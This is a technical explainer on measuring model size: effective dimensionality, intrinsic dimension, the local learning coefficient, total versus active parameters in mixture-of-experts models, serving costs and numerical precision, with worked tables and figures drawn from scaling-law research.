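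Their analysis also weakens the case for the curvature formula. In linear regression on a fixed dataset, adding a feature can raise the Hessian's eigenvalues but cannot lower them. For a fixed α, effective dimensionality therefore never falls as features are added, so it cannot explain the second descent. Maddox and colleagues had reported a linear example in which effective dimensionality did fall, which is hard to reconcile with the algebra.

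Curth and colleagues deliberately leave the question of deep networks open. Nakkiran's networks grew only by getting wider, so there is no equally obvious switch in how they grew to explain their peaks.

### Training in a random slice

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measured redundancy by experiment rather than from curvature. They illustrate intrinsic dimension with a problem that has 1,000 parameters and ten conditions. The first hundred parameters must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. From any solution, 990 independent directions lead to other solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes by a Generalized Notion* (2026) bases a general definition on the same subtraction.

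Nobody can count the solutions of a real network this way, so Li and colleagues estimated the number:

1. They froze the network's parameters at their random starting values.
2. They picked d random directions through that starting point.
3. They trained only d numbers, which set how far to move in each direction.
4. They repeated this with larger d until the network reached 90% of the performance of normal training.

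A network with 199,210 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits had an intrinsic dimension of about 750, or 0.4% of its parameter count. Across 20 such networks, parameter count varied by a factor of 24 and intrinsic dimension by a factor of 1.33, so nearly every extra parameter added redundancy. Network design also mattered, since a convolutional network with 44,426 parameters needed only about 290 dimensions for the same task.

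These numbers are low partly because the target is only 90% of the original network's performance. Li and colleagues found that fully matching the performance of a very well-tuned network could take almost as many dimensions as the network had parameters.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models that had already had general training, called pretraining. They started from the pretrained parameters and measured how many dimensions a model needed to learn a specific task. The tasks included MRPC, which is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, which is to decide whether two questions do.

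| Model | Dimensions for MRPC | Dimensions for QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

Adjusting RoBERTa-Large's 355 million parameters along 207 random directions was enough to reach 90% of the accuracy it gets from full training on MRPC. That is a low threshold for a yes-or-no question. If full training gives 90% accuracy, the target is 81%, and guessing would get about 50%.

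Across a wider set of models, those with more parameters tended to need fewer dimensions. Ideally, Aghajanyan and colleagues would have trained one design at many sizes, but that was too expensive, so their comparison mixes models with different pretraining. Pretraining clearly affects how many dimensions a model needs. BERT-Large has about as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large but needed five times as many dimensions for MRPC. As the researchers pretrained their own RoBERTa-Base, the number of dimensions it needed for each task fell steadily.

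The 207 numbers describe an adjustment to RoBERTa-Large and are useless without the model's own parameters. A low intrinsic dimension for a new task suggests that the model has already learned most of what the task requires. It does not mean that a model with only a few hundred parameters could perform the task.

### The local learning coefficient

MacKay's formula can miss directions that the data constrain. If the loss along a direction rises with the fourth power of the distance from the minimum, the curvature at the minimum is zero, so the formula does not count that direction. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, covers such cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapts the theory's central quantity to individual trained networks.

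The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how much room there is around a trained network. Consider all nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance, ε, of the trained network's loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power of the LLC. If the data constrain all d parameters in the ordinary way, with the loss rising as the square of the distance, the LLC is d/2. Any redundancy lowers it. With two parameters, u and v, measured from the minimum:

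| Shape of the loss | LLC | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1 | The data constrain both parameters |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | The data constrain only the sum |
| u² × v⁴ | 1/4 | The data constrain the parameters very weakly |

For y = a × b × x, the LLC is 1/2, because the data determine only one of the two parameter directions. The LLC is also the number of extra bits needed to describe the low-loss region each time the tolerance halves.

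Nobody can measure a volume in billions of dimensions directly, so Lau and colleagues sample it. Starting from the trained parameters, they take many small steps, each of which combines a move towards lower loss, some random noise and a pull back towards the starting point. They average the loss over the places visited and calculate

LLC ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss − loss of the trained network)

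where n is the number of training examples. The more directions the data constrain, the more the random steps raise the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show how this relates to the curvature formula. If the loss is exactly quadratic, the sampled estimate equals half of MacKay's count, which would be about 1.2 in the four-parameter example.

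Lau and colleagues found their estimates accurate on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the correct values are known from theory. When they trained ResNet18s with different settings, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave networks with lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images. These networks had the same number of parameters, and most fitted the training data almost perfectly, so neither parameter count nor training loss could have distinguished them.

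Language models are harder to measure. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) explains that the estimate depends on n, on how heavily the sampling weights the loss, and on how strongly it pulls the parameters towards their starting values. When Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the standard pull let each parameter drift by several times its own size. This changed the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer described the region around the trained model. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions overwhelmed the information from the data.

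They worked around this by moving one component of the model at a time and staying inside a region where its predictions held. They compared the geometry with each component's importance for matching brackets at 154 points in training. When a component became more important, the loss around it generally grew steeper, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it gave limited information about individual components.

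Sampling also converges slowly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that LLC estimates need many passes through the data, and proposes a way to estimate volume with less computation. The mathematics is unfinished even for small networks, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for cases that earlier formulas do not cover.

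### Rewriting a network without changing it

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a basic objection to measuring curvature. Many networks use rectified units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying all the weights in one layer by ten and dividing those in the next layer by ten changes the curvature of the loss without changing any output.

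The model y = a × b × x has the same problem. At any perfect fit, its one non-zero eigenvalue is a² + b². With α = 100, effective dimensionality comes out as follows:

| a | b | Product | Eigenvalue | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 37 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 3,600 | 0.97 |

All three versions make identical predictions, but the formula gives an effective dimensionality near 0 for one and near 1 for another. Dinh and colleagues proved that in deep networks the same technique can raise many eigenvalues above any chosen level at once.

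Maddox and colleagues accept the point and compare only networks with the same parametrization. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) treats the rewritten networks as pathological cases and argues that curvature and test error are correlated in practice. It cites a comparison of more than 40 measures in which those based on sharpness best predicted performance on new data. But in Maddox's experiment on width, one of those sharpness measures had a correlation of −0.84 with test loss, so it ranked the networks roughly backwards.

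Another response is to count the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues and ignore their size. Rescaling the layers cannot turn a curved direction into a flat one, so the count stays the same. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) shows that this count, the rank of the Hessian, is an upper bound on MacKay's measure. But the bound can be useless. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal* (2025) studied networks with a particular smooth activation function and found that every eigenvalue was non-zero at every size tested, so the count equaled the number of parameters.

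In theory, the local learning coefficient (LLC) handles changes of variables best, because Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, reversible ones leave it unchanged. Their estimator does not fully share this property, because it favours parameters close to the trained ones, as measured by ordinary distance, and rescaling the layers changes those distances.

### Which parameters count in a mixture-of-experts model

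For mixture-of-experts models, theorists disagree about which raw parameter count to start from. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives a limit on error that depends mainly on active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given token. The total number of experts affects the limit only through a separate term for the router's choices, which grows with the logarithm of that number. With eight active experts, going from 64 total experts to 256 raises that term by about 45%.

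*Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) is less favourable to the active count. For models that blend the outputs of all their experts, its measure of complexity grows with the parameters of every expert. Intuitively, the same concern may apply to sparse models, since different tokens use different experts and the training data have to determine them all.

Both results are worst-case bounds. A page explaining *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* describes experiments in which loss rose with the routing term over a moderate range, as the theory predicts, but very large pools of experts could improve performance again. According to the page, this may be because the experts had specialized, and the bound does not account for specialization.

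### Use in forecasts and laws

Forecasters want to predict what a model will do before anyone trains it, but all these measures require a trained model. Forecasters could try to predict effective dimensionality from parameter count, data and training method, but they can already use the same inputs to predict loss directly.

A regulator could take the measurement after training ends, but would then have to choose a task and a dataset. RoBERTa-Large has an intrinsic dimension of 207 on one task and 774 on another, and BERT-Base's figures for the same tasks differ by a factor of five. For effective dimensionality, the regulator would also have to fix α and a standard parameterization of the network. Otherwise, a developer could change the result by rescaling layers.

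Measuring effective dimensionality in large models can also take too much compute. The full Hessian of a model with a trillion parameters has 10²⁴ entries, so analysts can only estimate its largest eigenvalues. To measure intrinsic dimension, Aghajanyan and colleagues ran 100 rounds of training for each model and dataset, trying four learning rates in each round. An LLC sampling step takes only about as much compute as a training step, but the largest language model that Ji and colleagues mention in connection with LLC methods has 9 billion parameters, about 1/300 as many as Kimi K3.

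Even a standardized version that took little compute would be awkward as a legal threshold. Such thresholds generally place duties on models above a certain number, on the assumption that a higher number means a more capable model. But among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with lower effective dimensionality tend to perform better, and stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions to learn a task. A threshold on either measure could therefore cover weaker models and exempt stronger ones.

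## Mixture-of-experts models: total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model must hold all its parameters in memory but uses only some of them, called active parameters, for each token. Theorists therefore disagree about whether to count the total or only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active.

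### Inside one layer

An MoE layer keeps the attention part of an ordinary transformer layer but has many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of one. A small matrix called the router determines which experts process each token:

1. The router multiplies the token's row of numbers by its own parameters, which gives one score per expert.
2. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest scores. The rest do nothing for this token.
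3. Each chosen expert processes the row as an ordinary feed-forward part would.
4. The layer turns the chosen experts' scores into weights, multiplies each expert's output by its weight, and adds up the results.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and keeps the two with the highest scores. Their weights are commonly set in proportion to e raised to the score, so the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The next MoE layer has its own experts and its own router, which selects among them separately.

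Step 2 complicates training because a small change in a score usually leaves the same experts on top. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual solution, which is to train the router through the weights in step 4, since these change smoothly with the scores. Most designs also penalize uneven use of the experts, and many include shared experts, which process every token.

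Li, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, note that researchers have yet to see clear specialization even in the best MoE language models, although the word "expert" suggests a specialist in a field such as law or chemistry.

### Counting DeepSeek-V3

The model has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, according to DeepSeek's published configuration. The first three layers are dense. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which process any given token. Each expert consists of three 7,168 by 2,048 matrices, with 44 million parameters in total.

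| Component | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 58 × 256 × 0.044 = 653.9 | 58 × 8 × 0.044 = 20.4 |
| Shared experts | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Attention | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Feed-forward parts of the dense layers | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Embeddings, output layer and routers | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum | about 671 | about 37 |

The active column leaves out the input embedding table because each token uses only one row of it. Routed experts make up 97% of all the parameters but only 56% of the active ones. If DeepSeek had used 512 experts per layer instead of 256, the total would have been about 1.3 trillion, but the active count would have risen by only 0.1 billion, because the routers would have been larger.

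The rule C ≈ 6ND still works for estimating training compute if N is the active count. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the rule's estimates with a detailed count of operations and found a ratio close to one at every level of sparsity. The active count therefore also matters for laws that set thresholds in training compute.

These open-weight models came out between December 2024 and December 2025. Alibaba puts both numbers in the names of its Qwen models. The figures for Mistral Large 3 come from *MoE Model Sparsity*, an online collection of MoE configurations, and leave out the part that processes images.

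| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 673 | 39 | 5.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |

In the same collection, the active share of parameters has been falling over time. It lists Baidu's ERNIE 5, a closed model, at 2.4 trillion parameters with less than 3% active, or fewer than 72 billion. Kimi K3 has about four times as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but the two models' active counts could be much closer.

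### An effective parameter count

Clark and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried to combine the two counts into one. Their effective parameter count is the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss. They trained 168 models in six base sizes, with up to 512 experts per routed layer and three methods of routing. Each token used one expert in every other layer, so the base size was also the active count. They fitted this formula:

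log L = a log N + b log Ê + c log N log Ê + d

N is the active count. Ê is the number of experts, adjusted because gains taper off when there are very few or very many. The constants a and b are negative, so more active parameters or more experts lower the loss. But c is positive, which means that experts help less as N grows. To find the effective count, one sets the loss of the MoE model equal to that of a dense model and solves for the dense model's size. With 128 experts and the best of the three routing methods, the results are:

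| Active parameters | Effective parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 55 million | 11 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6 billion | 3.5 |
| 100 billion | about 155 billion | 1.5 |
| 937 billion | 937 billion | 1 |

The benefit of routing disappears at 937 billion active parameters for one method and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two. Clark and colleagues recommended routing for models of up to 1.3 billion active parameters.

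They also rewrote the formula in terms of computation per token and total parameters. In that form, nearly the same curve fitted models that ran one, two or four experts per token. Together, these two quantities therefore predicted loss well within one family of models trained in one way.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and they expected the predicted limit to rise with more data. That is 100 tokens per parameter for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, but only 0.14 for one with 937 billion, less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's ratio. The predicted limit therefore applies to enormous models trained on very little data for their size.

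### More data and finer experts

In 2024, a team led by Jan Ludziejewski challenged the prediction. According to Abnar and colleagues, the team attributed the diminishing returns partly to the fixed number of training tokens and partly to the fixed size of the experts. When the team varied both, MoE models outperformed dense ones at every compute budget.

Finer experts help because they give the router more combinations to choose from. A layer that runs one of 16 experts has 16 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and running four of the 64 pieces leaves the total and active parameter counts unchanged but allows 635,376 combinations. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* cites further evidence from fine-grained models with more than 50 billion parameters.

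Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group explain in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) why a fixed dataset was unfair to MoE models. They first worked out how each kind of model should divide its training compute between computation per token and number of tokens. By their formulas, with 10²⁰ operations of training compute, the best MoE model uses about 35% less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on about 54% more tokens. A dataset sized for a dense model therefore leaves an MoE model undertrained.

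They then trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to measure what they call efficiency leverage, the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs. In the main experiment they held the computation per token fixed and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. Loss kept falling as the share of active experts shrank, down to the smallest share they tried, 0.8%. Leverage also grew with training compute, contrary to Clark's prediction. For a model with optimally sized experts and 3.1% of them active, the fitted formula gives a leverage of roughly 4.5 at 10²⁰ operations and just over 7 at 10²².

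To test the formula, they trained Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The models' final losses differed by less than 0.01, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. Since the dense model used about seven times as much computation per token, the result matched the formula's prediction. However, the test covered only one pair of models, and leverage measures only computation, so it leaves out the memory needed for the 16.65 billion parameters not active for a given token.

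The two teams disagree about how small the experts should be. The 2024 study found that smaller was always better, whereas Tian and colleagues found that experts worked best with an inner width of about a sixth of the model's width. Experts smaller than that raised the loss, especially when the router distributed tokens unevenly. Tian and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their having tested smaller experts and tuned the training settings for each budget.

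### The best active share

Experiments have put the best share of active parameters anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, largely because they hold different quantities fixed. Tian and colleagues let the total grow freely, so adding experts carried no penalty. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, did the same in one part of their study, leaving between 0% and 98% of the experts inactive at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations. At every budget, the sparsest models had the lowest loss. As sparsity increased, the best total parameter count rose and the best active count fell. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same pattern in new training runs at five budgets when it counted only the model's arithmetic.

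When the total number of parameters is fixed, however, a sparser model can train on more tokens for the same compute, but it uses fewer parameters on each. Abnar and colleagues found that the best level of sparsity lay between the extremes and rose with the total. But at most compute budgets, models with fewer than about 500 million parameters did best with no inactive experts.

Their paper contradicts itself about the effect of a larger budget on a model of fixed size. The results and the appendix say that the best sparsity falls, while the discussion says that it rises. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, support the first version. They fitted a formula to over 280 training runs, with up to 5 billion total parameters and one full-sized expert per token. They then calculated the best number of experts for a model that has to fit in a given amount of memory,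 where 1 means a dense model:

| Training compute (operations) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

When memory is limited and training compute is plentiful, a model can be trained on so much text that more data hardly helps. A dense model, which uses all of its parameters on every token, then performs better than a mixture-of-experts model.

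Ludziejewski and colleagues also trained dense and MoE models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute. The MoE models with two and four experts did 36% and 61% less computation per token than the dense one, so they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. Both reached a lower loss, even when the dense model was trained past its compute-optimal length. MoE models therefore don't always waste memory, contrary to common belief. Ludziejewski and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an MoE model with *E* experts, where *E* is at most eight, will beat a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on *E* times as many tokens.

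Those wins depend on having more training text. Li and colleagues, at Fudan University and the company StepFun, tested whether an MoE model could still beat a dense model with the same total parameters, compute and data. They trained nearly 200 models with 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with 7 billion. The best share of active parameters was about 20% at both sizes. At 2 billion, MoE models with 15% to 48% of their parameters active beat a dense model that used the same compute, but the best one trained on 4.6 times as many tokens. When the MoE models reread the dense model's data instead of using more text, the best ones still predicted text with lower error than the dense model.

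Rereading did lower the MoE model's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter MoE model scored 32.9% if it had trained on fresh text and 24.6% if it had reread a smaller set. Guessing gets about 25%. The dense model, which had nearly twice the training compute, scored 31.3%. So the claim that MoE models outperform dense models on strictly equal terms holds for predicting text but not for this test.

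Li and colleagues also dispute Abnar's finding that the best sparsity depends on model size. They argue that Abnar's larger models were trained too little, which may have distorted the result. But Li and colleagues tested models only up to 7 billion parameters, so their results cannot settle this question for models a hundred times larger.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports 446 runs at Tencent that varied five factors: total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, the number of active experts and the proportion of active experts that are shared. The paper's formula had an average error of 0.006, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier formulas fitted to the same runs. According to the formula, the best number of active experts is about seven regardless of model size, while DeepSeek-V3 uses nine, including one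 shared expert.

Zhao and colleagues fixed the total parameters and the data but let compute grow, so they found much higher optimal active shares than Tian's team. Their formula gives 40% for a total of 30 billion parameters and 22% for 671 billion. Above those shares, loss rises again, because a larger active share with the same number of active experts means fewer, bigger experts to choose from. When they allow for running costs, the recommended share drops to between 5% and 9%, depending on how small an improvement they consider worthwhile. The figures for 671 billion parameters are also a long extrapolation, since the largest model they used to check the formula had 9 billion.

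### The geometric-mean rule

An informal rule says that an MoE model performs like a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of its two counts:

effective size ≈ √(total × active)

For DeepSeek-V3 this gives √(671 × 37), or about 158 billion. None of the scaling formulas above reduces to this rule, so its support has to come from comparisons between real models. Tian and colleagues supply two, one from their own experiment and one that they cite from DeepSeek's earlier work:

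| MoE model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Geometric mean | Dense model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 7 |
| Ling-mini-beta | 17.5 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

The rule is nearly exact for DeepSeekMoE, but its estimate for Ling-mini-beta is more than a third too low. It also leaves out training, which is a bigger problem. Tian's formula implies that the ratio of a model's effective size to its active parameter count grows with the compute budget, even if the model's proportions stay the same.

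The rule also conflicts with Clark's results. In a transformer of standard proportions, routing every other feed-forward layer among 128 experts makes the total parameter count about 43 times the active count. The rule then gives an effective size of 6.6 times the active count for a model of any size. Clark's formula instead gives 11 times at 5 million active parameters and 1.5 times at 100 billion.

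The comparison also has to specify whether the two models had the same training compute or the same training data. By the rule, Li's best MoE model with 7 billion parameters should perform like a dense model with about 3 billion. But it predicted text better than a dense model with 7 billion parameters that used the same compute, because it was trained on several times as much text. When the data is equal, the rule may be a fair first guess, but an error of 50% would be unsurprising.

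### Memorization and reasoning

An effective size based on loss can also hide differences between tasks. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue that extra experts improve memorization more than reasoning, and they prove a version of this for one-layer transformers.

The reasoning task is to determine from a list of connections between points whether two particular points share a neighbour. Attention must first put all the relevant information into a single row of numbers, which then goes to an expert. If the row is too narrow to hold that information, adding experts cannot recover what is missing. A dense model can solve the task if its width equals the number of points. But parameters grow with the square of the width, so an MoE model with 64 experts and the same total number of parameters is only about an eighth as wide.

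Memorization works differently, because the router can divide the inputs among the experts. To memorize arbitrary labels for a million inputs, a dense model needs on the order of a million parameters and uses all of them for every input. With 100 experts, each needs to learn only about 10,000 of the inputs. For inputs made of rows of 100 numbers, the proof gives an MoE model with roughly 10,000 active parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, though its total is still about a million.

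Experiments on small trained models agreed with the theory. Adding experts did not help models find the shortest path through a network, but MoE models memorized a phone book as well as dense models with the same total parameter count. Jelassi and colleagues then trained both kinds on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. MoE models roughly matched dense models of the same total size on world knowledge, with far fewer active parameters, but did worse on common sense and mathematics. Matching a dense model of equal total size is difficult because the dense model does much more arithmetic, but reasoning performance also levelled off when the researchers added experts while keeping the active parameter count fixed.

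Later studies found a less clear division. Abnar and colleagues compared models with the same loss but different sparsity. Sparsity made no visible difference on tests of world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation on each token. Letting models write out their reasoning step by step, which adds computation, helped MoE models more than dense models with similar active parameter counts.

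Ling-mini-beta does not fit the division well. It scored higher than its dense counterpart on MMLU, 53.1 to 51.1, as one would expect if experts store knowledge. But it also scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 29.8 to 23.7, and on a test of multi-step logic, by 61.3 to 55.6. It fell furthest behind on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0.

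Li and colleagues found that an MoE model's performance depends on the share of its parameters that are active. With 20% active, their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter MoE model beat the dense model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, including both mathematics tests, despite using about half the training compute. Many of the scores were low, such as 15.5% against 13.3% on grade-school mathematics, so some of these wins may be noise. Before fine-tuning, MoE models with more than 20% active did better than the dense model on knowledge but worse on reasoning, as Jelassi also found.

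The total count therefore seems a better guide to what an MoE model can memorize than to how well it reasons. This matters when estimating a closed model's size from the facts it recalls. Newer results on reasoning are too mixed to justify using the active count alone, since MoE models with few active parameters sometimes beat dense models with several times as many.

### What it costs to serve

All the experts have to be in memory, because any token might need any of them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on one chip.

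The cost of running a model depends on what it is doing. A model can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that during this stage an MoE model costs about as much to run as a dense model the size of its active parameter count.

When the model writes an answer, by contrast, it produces one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch parameters from memory at every step. Providers serve many users in one batch so that they share each fetch, but the routers send different tokens to different experts. If DeepSeek-V3's routers spread tokens evenly, a single token would use 3% of the routed experts in a layer, while a batch of 100 tokens would use about 96% of them. The chips would therefore fetch nearly the whole model at each step.

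A large enough batch makes up for this. According to Epoch AI, an H100 running a dense model needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic takes as long as fetching parameters. In DeepSeek-V3 each routed expert processes only one token in 32 on average, so by the same reasoning its experts would need a batch of about 9,600 tokens to reach that point. Providers that want fast answers have to use smaller batches, for which the total parameter count matters more than the active count.

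MoE models have other advantages over dense models of the same total size. They tend to have fewer layers, so fewer steps must happen one after another. Mixtral 8x22B, with 140 billion parameters, has 56 layers, while Meta's dense Llama 3 70B has 80. MoE models also pass less data between chips, and their attention is usually smaller, which saves memory on long texts.

Epoch AI combined these effects for GPT-4, using unofficial figures of 1.8 trillion total and 275 billion active parameters. It estimated that, for fast answers to short prompts, GPT-4 would cost about as much to run as a dense model with 950 billion parameters. It suggests that a model with an eighth of its parameters active costs about as much as a dense model half its total size, and one with a quarter active about as much as a dense model 65% of its size. These estimates assume that fetching parameters and communicating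 between chips matter equally, and they date from the H100 generation of hardware. They also imply that a closed model's speed is a better clue to its total parameters than to its active ones.

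## Numerical precision: what a parameter is worth at fewer bits

Quantization stores each of a model's parameters in fewer bits. This saves memory and leaves the parameter count unchanged, but it introduces rounding errors. Researchers' estimates of how much of its usefulness a parameter keeps differ by a factor of three for one common use of 4 bits.

### Rounding a weight

A 16-bit number has about 65,000 possible values. The 4-bit floating-point format on Nvidia's recent chips has only fifteen, which are zero and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's report *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains how to fit real weights into so few values. The software divides a block of neighbouring weights by a shared scale factor, chosen so that the largest becomes 6, and rounds each result to the nearest available value. Multiplying by the scale factor then restores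 the weights approximately. With a scale factor of 0.1, four weights might change like this:

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Rounded | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Restored | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The errors here are small. But if the fourth weight were 6.0, the scale factor would have to be 1, and the other three would be rounded to 0, −0.5 and 0. Small blocks limit how many weights one outlier can distort. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has 16 weights per block, and the open MXFP4 format has 32.

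The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Scale factors add a little to this. For example, the 4-bit format NVFP4 stores an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight and raises the 4-bit figure to about 39 GB.

Most 4-bit models also keep some parts at higher precision. *Qwen3.8 27B NVFP4* (Brieger, 2026) describes a 4-bit conversion of an open model with 27.78 billion parameters. The converted model needs about 20 GB, or nearly 6 bits per parameter. Hugging Face, the download site, lists it as having about 15 billion parameters because its counter treats each byte as one parameter, even when the byte holds two. So even for an open-weight model, the published count can be too low by almost half.

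### After training or during it

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. The better methods look for roundings that change each layer's output as little as possible on some sample text, instead of rounding each weight to the nearest value.

In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights during training, so it can adapt to the rounding errors. This does not speed up training, because the multiplications still run at high precision. To speed it up, developers also have to round the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, so that the chip can multiply two low-precision numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones. Both the rule C ≈ 6ND for training compute and the EU's rules count operations equally at any precision.

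Even a 4-bit training run keeps a master copy of the weights at 32 bits, because many updates are too small to change a weight stored at 4 bits. The memory calculation above therefore applies to running a model, not to training one.

### A law for effective parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that low-precision training works like a reduction in model size. Their effective parameter count is the size of a 16-bit model of the same design that would reach the same loss on the same data:

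effective N = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_c/γ_c))

P_w, P_a and P_c are the numbers of bits used for the weights, the activations and the cache, which holds results for each token the model has read. Each γ measures how sensitive the corresponding part is to rounding. The effective count replaces N in Chinchilla's formula for loss.

The fitted version adds a constant to each exponent, which the paper leaves out of its main formula to keep it readable. For weights, γ is 2.67 and the constant is 0.30, so at 4 bits the factor is 1 − e^(−4/2.67 + 0.30), or 0.70. The other fitted constants give:

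| Part of the model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Activations | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Cache | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Product | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

By this law, a model with a billion parameters trained entirely at 4 bits performs like a 16-bit model with 190 million parameters. Activations account for most of this reduction. The law's factor for activations falls to zero at about 3.1 bits, which fits the team's experience that training often broke down with 3-bit activations.

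The law also implies a best precision. If the cost of arithmetic is proportional to the number of bits, a developer can train a billion parameters at 16 bits, two billion at 8 bits or four billion at 4 bits for the same money. The effective parameter counts are 0.99, 1.66 and 0.76 billion, respectively. The effective count is highest near 7 bits, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that 7 to 8 bits is the most efficient choice.

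They fitted the law to more than 465 training runs, mostly of models with 30 to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens. They then tested it on larger models, of up to about 1.7 billion parameters, using floating-point formats. Five models with the same cost by this measure trained on the same amount of text:

| Precision | Parameters | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 220 million | 3.198 |
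| 16 bits | 440 million | 3.057 |
| 8 bits | 880 million | 3.009 |
| 6 bits | 1.17 billion | 2.997 |
| 4 bits | 1.76 billion | 3.233 |

The result supports the predicted optimum, but the 4-bit figure depends heavily on how the team rounded values. The team used a single scale factor for each table of activations, so one outlier could affect thousands of values. In a separate test, finer scaling made activations much less sensitive to rounding.

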